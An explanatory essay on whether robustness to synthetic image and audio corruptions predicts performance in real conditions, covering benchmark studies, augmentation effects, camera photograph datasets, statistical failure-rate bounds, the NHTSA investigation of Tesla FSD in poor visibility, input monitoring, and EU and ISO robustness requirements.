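Software generated most of the noise, blur and fog in the tests described so far. A biologist choosing a classifier for a foggy valley needs to know whether a model that handles simulated fog also handles real fog. Two large comparisons of synthetic and real conditions reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes (edits to existing pictures) carried over little or not at all to natural ones (unedited pictures from other sources). Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, 2025) compared scores on software corruptions with scores on photographs of real bad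 weather. They found a correlation of 0.759 and concluded that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones.

### Effective robustness

A model's accuracy under a shift depends partly on how good the model is in general. To measure this dependence, Taori and colleagues took 78 classifiers with no special training for robustness. They compared each one's accuracy on the usual ImageNet test with its accuracy on ImageNetV2, a second set of photographs that other researchers collected to reproduce the first. After rescaling each accuracy p to log(p / (1 − p)), the results fell almost exactly on a straight line. This line gives a baseline β(x), the accuracy to expect under the shift from an ordinary model with clean accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is its accuracy beyond that baseline:

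ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_clean(f)).

For example, the paper describes two hypothetical models. Model A is 80% accurate on the standard test and 75% accurate under a shift, while model B scores 90% and 76%. If ordinary models with the same standard-test accuracies score 68% and 81% under the shift, A has an effective robustness of +7 percentage points and B has −5, although B is slightly more accurate under the shift.

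Effective robustness, like relative corruption error, is useful for judging training methods but a poor basis for choosing a model. Researchers also need what Taori and colleagues call relative robustness, the difference a training method makes to a model's accuracy under the shift. In one test, a classifier's score depended on its worst answer among neighbouring video frames. Models trained against adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than a ResNet-50 without such training.

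To test whether robustness transfers, Taori and colleagues calculated the effective robustness of models with special training or extra data, both on the average of many corruptions and on ImageNetV2. The correlation between the two was only 0.24, and it was −0.05 when adversarial attacks replaced the corruptions. Some single corruptions, such as changed brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than the average did, but training on them produced little effective robustness.

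The main exception was training on far more data, though in 2020 even that helped only a little. In the best case, a model trained on 300 million extra images lost 7.5 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 predicted by the baseline.

### What the correlation of 0.759 shows

Agnihotri and colleagues studied segmentation, in which a model assigns a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel. All their models were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in ordinary weather. They applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to Cityscapes pictures at severity 3. For real conditions they used ACDC, which contains photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow. They scored the models by mean intersection over union, which is the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the area that either covers, calculated for each class and then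 averaged.

Models' scores under synthetic corruption and in real conditions can correlate highly even when the models are equally robust. For example, three models might score 60, 70 and 80 on clean pictures. If each loses 10 points under software corruption and 15 in real bad weather, the two sets of scores correlate perfectly.

The standard way to remove this effect is a partial correlation. Write C, S and R for the scores on clean, synthetic and real-weather pictures. The correlation between S and R that remains after accounting for C is

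(r_SR − r_CS r_CR) / √((1 − r_CS²)(1 − r_CR²)).

With r_SR = 0.759, the correlation that remains between the synthetic and real scores after controlling for the clean score depends heavily on how strongly each correlates with the clean score. It is 0.53 if both of those correlations are 0.7, 0.33 if both are 0.8, and practically zero if both are 0.87.

Agnihotri and colleagues do not report either of these correlations or otherwise control for the clean score. A larger study from the same group, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), reports a strong positive correlation between segmentation models' clean scores and their scores under corruption. It repeats the comparison with ACDC, again without controlling for clean scores. Some of the 0.759 therefore very probably reflects general quality, but the published figures don't show how much. The researchers could find out without new experiments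 by fitting one line that predicts synthetic scores from clean scores and another that predicts ACDC scores from clean scores, then correlating the residuals.

The two papers are compatible. Better models tend to do better on everything, so the raw correlation is high, but the extra robustness from special training may still not transfer to real conditions.

The studies also differ in what they count as real conditions. The natural shifts in the 2020 study are mostly new collections of photographs and neighbouring video frames, and none is a set of bad-weather pictures. Its correlation of 0.24 is good evidence that corruption tests don't measure robustness in general, but much weaker evidence that simulated fog fails to predict real fog, since a dataset like ImageNetV2 can hardly be used to test that.

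A raw correlation between scores on synthetic corruptions and performance in real conditions might be enough for someone choosing among existing models. But if general model quality explains most of that correlation, a test on clean data would rank the models about as well, and the corruption test would add little. A developer deciding whether to train on artificial noise needs evidence on whether that training improves performance in real conditions.

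A correlation also does not measure how much performance is lost. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* compared ordinary corruptions with a newer kind that takes the distance of objects into account. Object detectors' average scores on the two kinds correlated strongly, yet the detectors failed almost completely on some of the distance-aware corruptions, including fog and two kinds of motion blur. A test with the simpler corruptions would have put these detectors in roughly the right order but greatly overstated how well they handle fog.

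### Snow, fog and night

Agnihotri and colleagues also matched single corruptions with single kinds of weather:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Software frost predicted performance in real fog better than software fog did. The frost corruption lays a partly transparent picture of ice over the scene, and the researchers suggest that this affects models somewhat as fog does. Software snow had the highest correlation, although to a person it looks quite different from real snow. A corruption's name and appearance are therefore poor guides to which real condition it stands for.

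The figure for fog may be low because real fog hides a distant car more than a near one, while the standard program works on a flat picture and has no information about distance. The brightness corruption in the ImageNet-C code is a poor test of performance at night because it makes pictures lighter, so the low correlation is unsurprising. A corruption that darkens pictures and adds sensor noise would be a fairer match.

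These figures are given to three decimals but are less precise than that. The paper lists 26 combinations of architecture and image network for Cityscapes. With about that many models, a correlation below roughly 0.39 could easily be chance, and the fog and night correlations are both below that. The snow result is much firmer, with a 95% interval of about 0.72 to 0.94 if the models count as independent. Like the average, though, it has no control for clean scores, and it comes from a single severity level. It is good evidence that software snow ranks segmentation models in roughly the right order for real snow, but not that training on software snow would help.

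### Training that resembles the test

Developers can raise a corruption score by altering their training pictures, a practice called data augmentation. The rules of ImageNet-C require developers to leave its test corruptions out of training, but *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) showed that this is not enough to keep the test fair.

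The researchers first trained several models on small images, using a different kind of edit for each model, and tested them all on motion blur. Models trained with shifted, slanted or rotated pictures did much better than a model trained without such edits, while colour changes did not help. The training program overlaid several edited copies of each picture, and overlaid copies that are slightly shifted look like a blur. Some models had therefore trained on something close to motion blur, although none had trained on motion blur itself.

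To measure this closeness, Mintun and colleagues describe each edit or corruption t by its average effect on a network's internal features:

f(t) = average over images x of [features(t(x)) − features(x)].

The distance between a training scheme and a corruption is then

d = min over a of ‖ f(a) − f̄(c) ‖,

where a runs over a large sample of the edits that the scheme can produce and f̄(c) is the average for the corruption. They use the closest edit instead of the average one because a model needs only a few relevant examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it.

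One study trained a model with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine basic image edits. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, error tended to be lower when the combination included an edit close to the corruption, with a rank correlation above 0.6 between distance and error. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between pictures that the features used to measure distance represent it badly.

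If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that resemble nothing in the training. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles, a checkerboard and wave patterns. They set the strengths so that a ResNet-50 with default training found both sets about equally hard. These are the error rates:

| Training of the ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C | New corruptions |
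|---|---|---|
| Default | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, and AugMix, which overlays edited copies of them, improve on default training by 8.8 and 8.9 points on ImageNet-C. On a new set of corruptions, Patch Gaussian's improvement falls to 1.1 points and AugMix's to 5.3. Five networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no such pattern. Three of them did better on the new set than on ImageNet-C, so the new corruptions are not simply harder.

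A good score on a public benchmark can therefore stop being reliable evidence of robustness, even if no one breaks the rules. Once the list of corruptions is public, developers try many training schemes and publish those that lower the benchmark error. The published schemes will tend to be ones whose edits resemble the listed corruptions. Mintun and colleagues compare the edits to a training set and the corruptions to a test set. On that view, ImageNet-C has only 15 test items, and researchers have looked at all of them many times.

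One proposed remedy is to test on a second set of corruptions, unlike the first, that developers don't use while designing a method. The four development corruptions of ImageNet-C are too similar to the main 15 to serve this purpose. Developers would eventually design their methods around any published replacement too, so a test organiser would have to keep the second set private or renew it regularly.

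Testing a model on held-out corruptions such as sparkles and checkerboards shows whether its robustness is broad, but not whether it can handle a particular condition such as fog. For that, Mintun and colleagues suggest using corruptions that are as close as possible to real conditions by their measure. They also suggest that resemblance may explain why earlier studies disagreed about transfer to real data, although they did not test this. The explanation would fit one of the exceptions that Taori and colleagues report, in which DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R, where much of the change is in texture and colour.

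### Photographs of a screen

A camera can introduce real degradation while the picture's content stays the same. For ImageNet-ES, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and took 202,000 photographs of them. They switched two ceiling lamps on or off and varied three camera settings: ISO (the sensor's sensitivity to light), shutter speed and aperture (the width of the lens opening). The test half combines three values of each, for 27 manual settings, and adds shots with automatic exposure. These are accuracies on pictures from 200 classes:

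| | Original files | Automatic exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 87.0% | 53.3% | 61.4% | 84.0% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.3% | 62.0% | 66.2% | 86.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| DINOv2, largest version | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

The researchers picked the best setting by its accuracy on the test pictures, so the last column is an upper limit for a camera with one fixed setting. It still shows that most of the loss comes from the exposure rather than from photographing a screen. Part of the loss in the other columns is unavoidable, because some photographs are so dark or bright that little of the picture remains.

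Models that are more accurate on the original files again tend to be more accurate on the photographs. Across the 11 models in the full table, accuracy on the originals has a correlation of 0.91 with average accuracy over the manual settings. There are exceptions, such as EfficientNet-B3, which is slightly more accurate than SwinV2-B on the photographs despite being 3.7 points less accurate on the originals.

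In a second experiment, Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with different edits to the training images to test whether gains on synthetic corruptions carry over to the camera photographs. Adding DeepAugment and AugMix to basic colour edits raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered accuracy on the test photographs from 50.4% to 49.1%. When they instead replaced half of the training images with photographs from the same room, accuracy on the test photographs rose to 54.5% and accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed about the same, at 51.4%.

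A gain of almost 6 points on the benchmark brought no gain with the camera. The 1.3-point fall is too small to show that these edits do harm, especially since the test photographs show only 1,000 different pictures. In the first table, a ResNet-50 with the same two methods does score 11 points higher on the photographs than a plain one, but the paper also lists a larger pre-training dataset for that model, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the edits from the effect of more data.

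### What a screen leaves out

Baek and colleagues acknowledge two limits of photographing a display. A flat picture doesn't interact with light as a solid object does, so a lamp to one side casts no new shadow on the animal in the picture. The screen also produces its own light, whereas a real animal only reflects it. Two further limits follow from the set-up. All parts of the picture are at nearly the same distance from the camera, so a wide aperture can't blur the background while leaving the animal sharp. The pictures also don't move, so a slow shutter doesn't blur them as it would a running animal.

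The second of the acknowledged limits turned out to matter a great deal. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025), much of the same team describe ImageNet-ES Diverse, a set of 192,000 photographs under six kinds of lighting. They present it as a dataset of objects that don't emit light, but the appendix explains that 1,000 banners replaced the screen. The subjects are therefore still flat pictures, now lit only by the lamps. Twelve models averaged 90.7% on the original files and the following on the photographs:

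| Choice of camera setting | Screen | Banners |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Random manual setting | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| Best fixed setting, chosen with labels | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |

Automatic exposure did worse than a randomly chosen manual setting in photographs of a screen, but clearly better in photographs of banners. The result for real cameras reversed when only the display material and the lighting changed, which is a reason for caution about every other result from photographs of a screen.

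Lens, a method the paper introduces, photographs the same scene with several camera settings and keeps the photograph on which the model is most confident. The model never changes, so it cannot collapse. Lens scores about 26 points higher than automatic exposure on both sets. On the banners, however, one well-chosen fixed setting does almost as well, so most of the benefit there comes from avoiding bad exposures.

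Baek and colleagues also compared Lens with test-time adaptation on a ResNet-18. Adaptation works well on synthetic corruptions, but it did not reliably help with real ones. On photographs of the screen with automatic exposure, the correction that blends stored and incoming batch statistics lowered accuracy from 39.2% to 34.2%, and Tent lowered it to 32.0%. On the banners, the same correction raised accuracy from 13.1% to 20.0%, and Tent raised it to 16.0%. Mixed lighting within a batch could explain the drop in accuracy on the screen photographs, because the correction needs images that share a degradation.

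Lens scored 73.8% on the screen and 34.6% on the banners, but the comparison favours it because it could choose among 27 photographs of each scene, while the adaptation methods received only photographs taken with automatic exposure. Taking all 27 takes 2.4 seconds, and a moving subject may leave the frame in that time. A version limited to 18 short exposures takes 0.16 seconds and is as accurate on the screen, but its accuracy drops to 25.1% on the banners, where a short exposure collects little light.

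### Simulated and recorded noise in speech

Recorded background noise is easy to obtain, so speech researchers can compare it directly with artificial noise. In *NOPE-HYPE*, Patel, Behera and Sharma (2026) compared the two as training noise. They fine-tuned Whisper and SeamlessM4T to translate spoken English into written Hindi, using the same 50 hours of speech each time and changing only the added noise.

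Gaussian noise sounds like a steady hiss. Pink noise has more of its power at low frequencies. The recorded noise came from 12 places, such as a café, a car and a laundry room. For the simulated noise, a program measured recordings of such places and imitated their mix of frequencies, slow changes in loudness, sudden clicks and background voices. The score is BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's word sequences match a reference translation, and higher is better:

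| Noise in training | Whisper | SeamlessM4T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 47.6 |
| Gaussian | 30.0 | 46.5 |
| Pink | 34.0 | 47.6 |
| Recorded | 35.6 | 49.0 |
| Simulated | 35.5 | 49.0 |

Training with Gaussian noise gave worse results than training with no noise, by a substantial 4.2 points for Whisper and by 1.1 points for SeamlessM4T. The SeamlessM4T loss is less certain, because that model's results in the paper's other experiments sometimes vary by more than a point between random seeds. Simulated and recorded noise gave nearly the same results for both models.

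The table may not measure performance in noise, so it may not support Patel and colleagues' claim that Gaussian noise is a weak proxy for real environments. Its test set is unnamed, and the score of 49.0 matches the paper's scores on clean speech and is higher than every score on noisy speech elsewhere in the paper. If the test speech was clean, the table shows which training noise gives the best translation of clean speech.

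The experiments that the paper clearly labels as noisy give better evidence. On noisy speech, SeamlessM4T scored 47.0 after training with the full simulator and 45.1 with a version that copied only the mix of frequencies. Adding background voices raised the score from 46.5 to 47.9, with little variation between seeds. Artificial noise that has the right frequencies but no voices or changes over time therefore leaves out something that affects the model's performance, much as fog added by software leaves out the effect of distance.

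The program took its measurements from the same collection that supplied the recorded noise, so the tie shows that a few measured properties capture most of what was useful in those recordings. Neither comparison shows that simulation can replace recording, and a developer preparing for a factory hall or a ship's engine room would still have to record there first.

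## From a test score to a claim about deployment

A model can score well on corrupted inputs and still fail often in use. To get from the score to the claim that the model is safe to deploy, a developer has to assume all of the following:

1. The test covers the corruptions that occur in use.
2. The score weights them by how often they occur.
3. Inputs go through the same resizing, compression and hardware in use as in the test.
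4. The test had enough independent trials to reveal an unacceptable failure rate.
5. The model in use is the one that the developer tested.

The developer also has to decide what failure rate is acceptable, which depends on how much harm an error does. A biologist can accept a much higher error rate from a model that labels deer than a driver can from a model that detects cars.

### Corruptions missing from the test

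A list of corruptions doesn't show which ones are missing. The 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C, for instance, do not include sun glare. Even a listed corruption may not represent the real condition of the same name, since performance on software-generated fog was a poor predictor of how well segmentation models handled real fog.

A draft standard on statistical robustness tests from ISO/IEC (2025), the international standards bodies, describes two ways to list the corruptions to test. A developer can work top-down by dividing the conditions of use into categories, such as weather and lighting, and deriving corruptions from each. The developer can also work bottom-up by collecting failures from the field and looking for kinds of corruption that nobody had foreseen, but this is possible only after something has gone wrong and someone has recorded it. The draft also requires tests of meaningful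 combinations of corruptions.

### Weighting by frequency

Suppose a model receives inputs in these proportions:

| Inputs | Share | Accuracy | Errors, as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95% | 98% | 1.9% |
| Mildly degraded | 4% | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severely degraded | 1% | 40% | 0.6% |
| All | 100% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

Only 1% of the inputs are severely degraded, but they cause about a fifth of all errors. The unweighted average of the three accuracies is 76%, which implies a 24% error rate and greatly overstates how often the model fails for this user.

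The 97.1% depends on the share of inputs in each condition as well as on the model. If a foggy month raised the share of severely degraded inputs to 5% and reduced the share of clean inputs by the same amount, accuracy would fall to 94.8%, and the severely degraded inputs would cause 57% of the errors. ISO/IEC give a similar example for speech recognition, in which a system validated on equal numbers of men and women may perform differently if 80% of its users are men.

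Counting all errors equally can also mislead. If an error on a severely degraded input did ten times as much harm as an error on any other input, errors on the 1% of inputs that are severely degraded would cause 72% of the harm.

An operator can estimate the shares, which benchmarks don't supply, by having people grade a random sample of recorded inputs. If the graders found 10 severely degraded images in 1,000, the true share could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. The overall error rate would then be between 2.6% and 3.4%, even if the three accuracies were known exactly.

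### Changes between the test and the deployed system

Image processing that seems harmless can substantially change results. In VLM-RobustBench, enlarging the pictures lowered scores by up to 34 points. Hardware can also affect results, because developers often store a model's parameters less precisely to fit it onto a small device. ISO/IEC recommend checking statistically that a change of arithmetic or software doesn't take the model outside the limits it met during validation. A simple version of this check is to run the same corrupted inputs on the test computer and the device, and count how many answers differ.

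The model may also change after the test. A supplier can replace it with a new version, and test-time adaptation changes it after every batch. For models that keep learning, the draft requires assessments on both the new and earlier data.

### How much a run without failures proves

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with such a run, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

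(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, a developer can claim a failure rate below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. If 1% of the 30,000 inputs were severely degraded, the model was tested on only about 300 of them, and its failure rate on such inputs could still be as high as 1%. To make a claim about fog, a developer has to run most of the trials in fog.

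Video makes it easy to overestimate n because neighbouring frames show nearly the same objects in the same light. If the model classifies one frame correctly, it will probably classify the next one correctly too, so the next frame adds little evidence. A camera at 30 frames per second records 108,000 frames in an hour, but that would give a bound of about 0.003% only if the frames were independent.

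In the extreme case, the scene changes every ten seconds and all 300 frames of a scene succeed or fail together. The hour then contains only 360 independent trials, and the bound is 0.8%. For partial dependence, a common approximation of the effective number of trials is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) r),

where m is the number of frames per scene and r is the correlation between failures within a scene. With m = 300 and r = 0.5, this gives about 720 trials, only twice as many as in the extreme case. All of the scenes may also come from one camera on one foggy evening, which makes them weaker evidence about other places.

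Corruption benchmarks have a similar limitation, because they reuse each photograph many times.

### Whether a ranking needs less

Someone choosing between models may not need an absolute failure rate. A test that is too harsh lowers every model's score but can still rank the models correctly. Street-scene models' scores under software corruption correlate with their scores in real bad weather, which gives some support to using a benchmark this way. The ISO/IEC draft likewise recommends two of its methods for comparing models but not for judging a single model. One estimates the smallest change to an input that would alter the model's decision, and the other measures how curved the model's output space is.

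The ranking of two models still depends on how often each condition occurs, unless one model is at least as accurate in every condition. Suppose a second model is 97% accurate on clean inputs, 92% on mildly degraded ones and 70% on severely degraded ones. Its unweighted average is 86%, compared with 76% for the first model. But with the shares in the table, its overall accuracy is 96.5%, compared with 97.1% for the first model. If mildly degraded inputs stay at 4%, the second model becomes more accurate overall once the severely degraded share exceeds about 2.8%.

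A ranking also can't show whether the best model is good enough. An operator who can choose to deploy none of the models needs an estimate of the absolute failure rate.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that detects the road ahead using only cameras, and the driver is responsible for supervising it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. The closing summary of the investigation's first phase, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports nine crashes, one of them fatal.

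The investigation concerns the part of FSD that is supposed to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this feature in 2021, when it began phasing out radar. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the feature failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

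Tesla began developing an update to the detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. When the first phase ended, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and added six recent incidents for review. In July it sent Tesla a detailed list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. By early December there was no sign of a recall or of the investigation closing, so the defect is still only alleged.

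Many of the questions in the letter correspond to the premises above:

| Premise | What NHTSA requested |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The number of fog, glare and dust examples in the detector's training, validation and test data |
| Frequency | Monthly mileage in each driving mode |
| Same processing and hardware | The hardware versions that have a new way of processing camera signals, and how its capability differs between them |
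| Enough trials | The size of the test data, with counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms |
| Same model | The FSD and firmware versions at the time of each crash |

The nine crashes show that this kind of failure occurs, but not how often. Dividing nine by 3.2 million vehicles would not give a useful rate, because many of those vehicles may rarely use FSD, and NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. The mileage requested in the letter would not be enough either, because it is broken down by driving mode and vehicle model but not by weather. Calculating a crash rate in fog requires the number of miles driven in fog, and judging that rate requires a comparable figure for human drivers.

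The letter also asks Tesla to justify public statements about FSD, including a company post saying it "can drive in whiteout conditions". A claim like this doesn't specify how severe the conditions are or how often the system fails in them, so no test result could properly support it.

### Noticing degraded inputs without labels

A deployed system has no correct answers with which to measure its accuracy. Its operator can track signals that often accompany errors:

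| Signal | How it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Input quality | Compare sharpness, brightness or signal-to-noise ratio with the values seen in validation | A small blur may cover the one detail that matters |
| Confidence | Watch for a fall in the model's average confidence | The model may be confidently wrong |
| Mix of answers | Compare how often each class appears with past records | Deer moving away for the winter look like a fault |
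| Agreement | Compare answers on altered copies of the input, or from another sensor | All of them may give the same wrong answer |

Confidence is especially unreliable for a self-updating model, which can grow more confident as it collapses. The ISO/IEC draft treats low uncertainty across all predictions as a sign of robustness, so a collapsed model could score very well on that measure.

None of these signals reliably reveals an input that is wrong but looks normal, such as a fluent mistranscription or an incomplete table from a tool.

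False alarms limit what a monitor can do, because severe degradation is usually rare. With the same mix of inputs as before, a monitor that flags 90% of the severely degraded inputs and 5% of the rest would flag 5.9% of all inputs, and only about 15% of those would be severely degraded. The monitor is still useful if a person can check the flagged inputs. If that person is always right, and the false alarms are unrelated to the model's errors, the share of wrong answers falls from 2.9% to 2.2%, compared with 2.7% if the person checks the same number of inputs at random.

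In a car, the same false-alarm rate could be intolerable. Raising the threshold reduces needless alerts and braking but misses more real degradation, and NHTSA asks Tesla to describe any such trade-offs. If a monitor averages over two seconds of video to avoid false alarms, a car at 108 km/h travels 60 metres before the monitor can react, and the driver then needs time to respond. The form of the alert may matter too. In its letter, NHTSA asks why a 2024 update changed one FSD warning from red to yellow and removed its chime.

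Monitoring is harder in a camera-only system because the monitor depends on the same degraded images as the driving software. With a second kind of sensor, the monitor can detect when that sensor's readings conflict with the camera images, as long as the same conditions don't disable both.

Labelling a small sample by hand is still the most direct check. ISO/IEC require operators to collect representative data regularly, and more often for riskier uses, and to apply the same thresholds as in validation. A random sample of 300 inputs would contain only about three severely degraded ones. An operator with the monitor described above could instead label 150 flagged inputs and 150 unflagged ones. About 23 of the flagged inputs would be severely degraded. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the stream would still give an unbiased estimate of the overall rate. The unflagged group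 is needed because only it can reveal errors the monitor misses.

### What European law and technical standards require

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, including many used in recruitment and medicine, to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life (European Commission, *Article 15*). They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their environment. Providers can achieve this partly through backup or fail-safe plans. Article 15 covers adversarial inputs separately, under cybersecurity.

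For systems that continue to learn in use, the article requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. It doesn't mention models that collapse by learning from their own pseudo-labels, but its requirement that systems perform consistently seems to cover that case.

The article sets no minimum accuracy and lists no corruptions. Its duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

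Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has requested "harmonised" standards on several subjects, including robustness. If a provider follows such a standard, its system can be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies responsible, adopted exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026.

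The robustness standard looks unlikely to be ready by that date. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July overview from Luxembourg, lists no European robustness standard among the main published ones. DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the project start date for the robustness part (Part 5) of its *AI trustworthiness framework*.

International standards are further along. ISO/IEC have published an overview of assessment methods, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), and a standard on proving robustness mathematically, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). The draft on statistical tests would be the third part of this series. Voting on it has closed, but ISO/IEC still list it as under development.

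The draft requires developers to set and justify their thresholds before testing, so they cannot pick a limit afterwards to fit the model's results. Developers still choose the numbers, however, and one of the draft's main criteria measures only how much performance a model loses. Any score based only on performance loss can favour the less accurate model, so the limit on loss needs to be combined with a minimum accuracy under corruption.

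Until the European standards are ready, providers can use national guidance. A non-binding guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, advises that a high-risk system should be able to detect inputs outside its intended domain and stop safely if it can't guarantee robustness. One of its examples is a proposed test for a system that detects false complaints. The test randomly replaces 5% of the words in each complaint with words from a general Spanish vocabulary and measures how much the output varies. These replacements can change the facts of a complaint, so some changes in the output may be correct. Typing errors that leave names, numbers and negations intact would be a better test of robustness to corruption.
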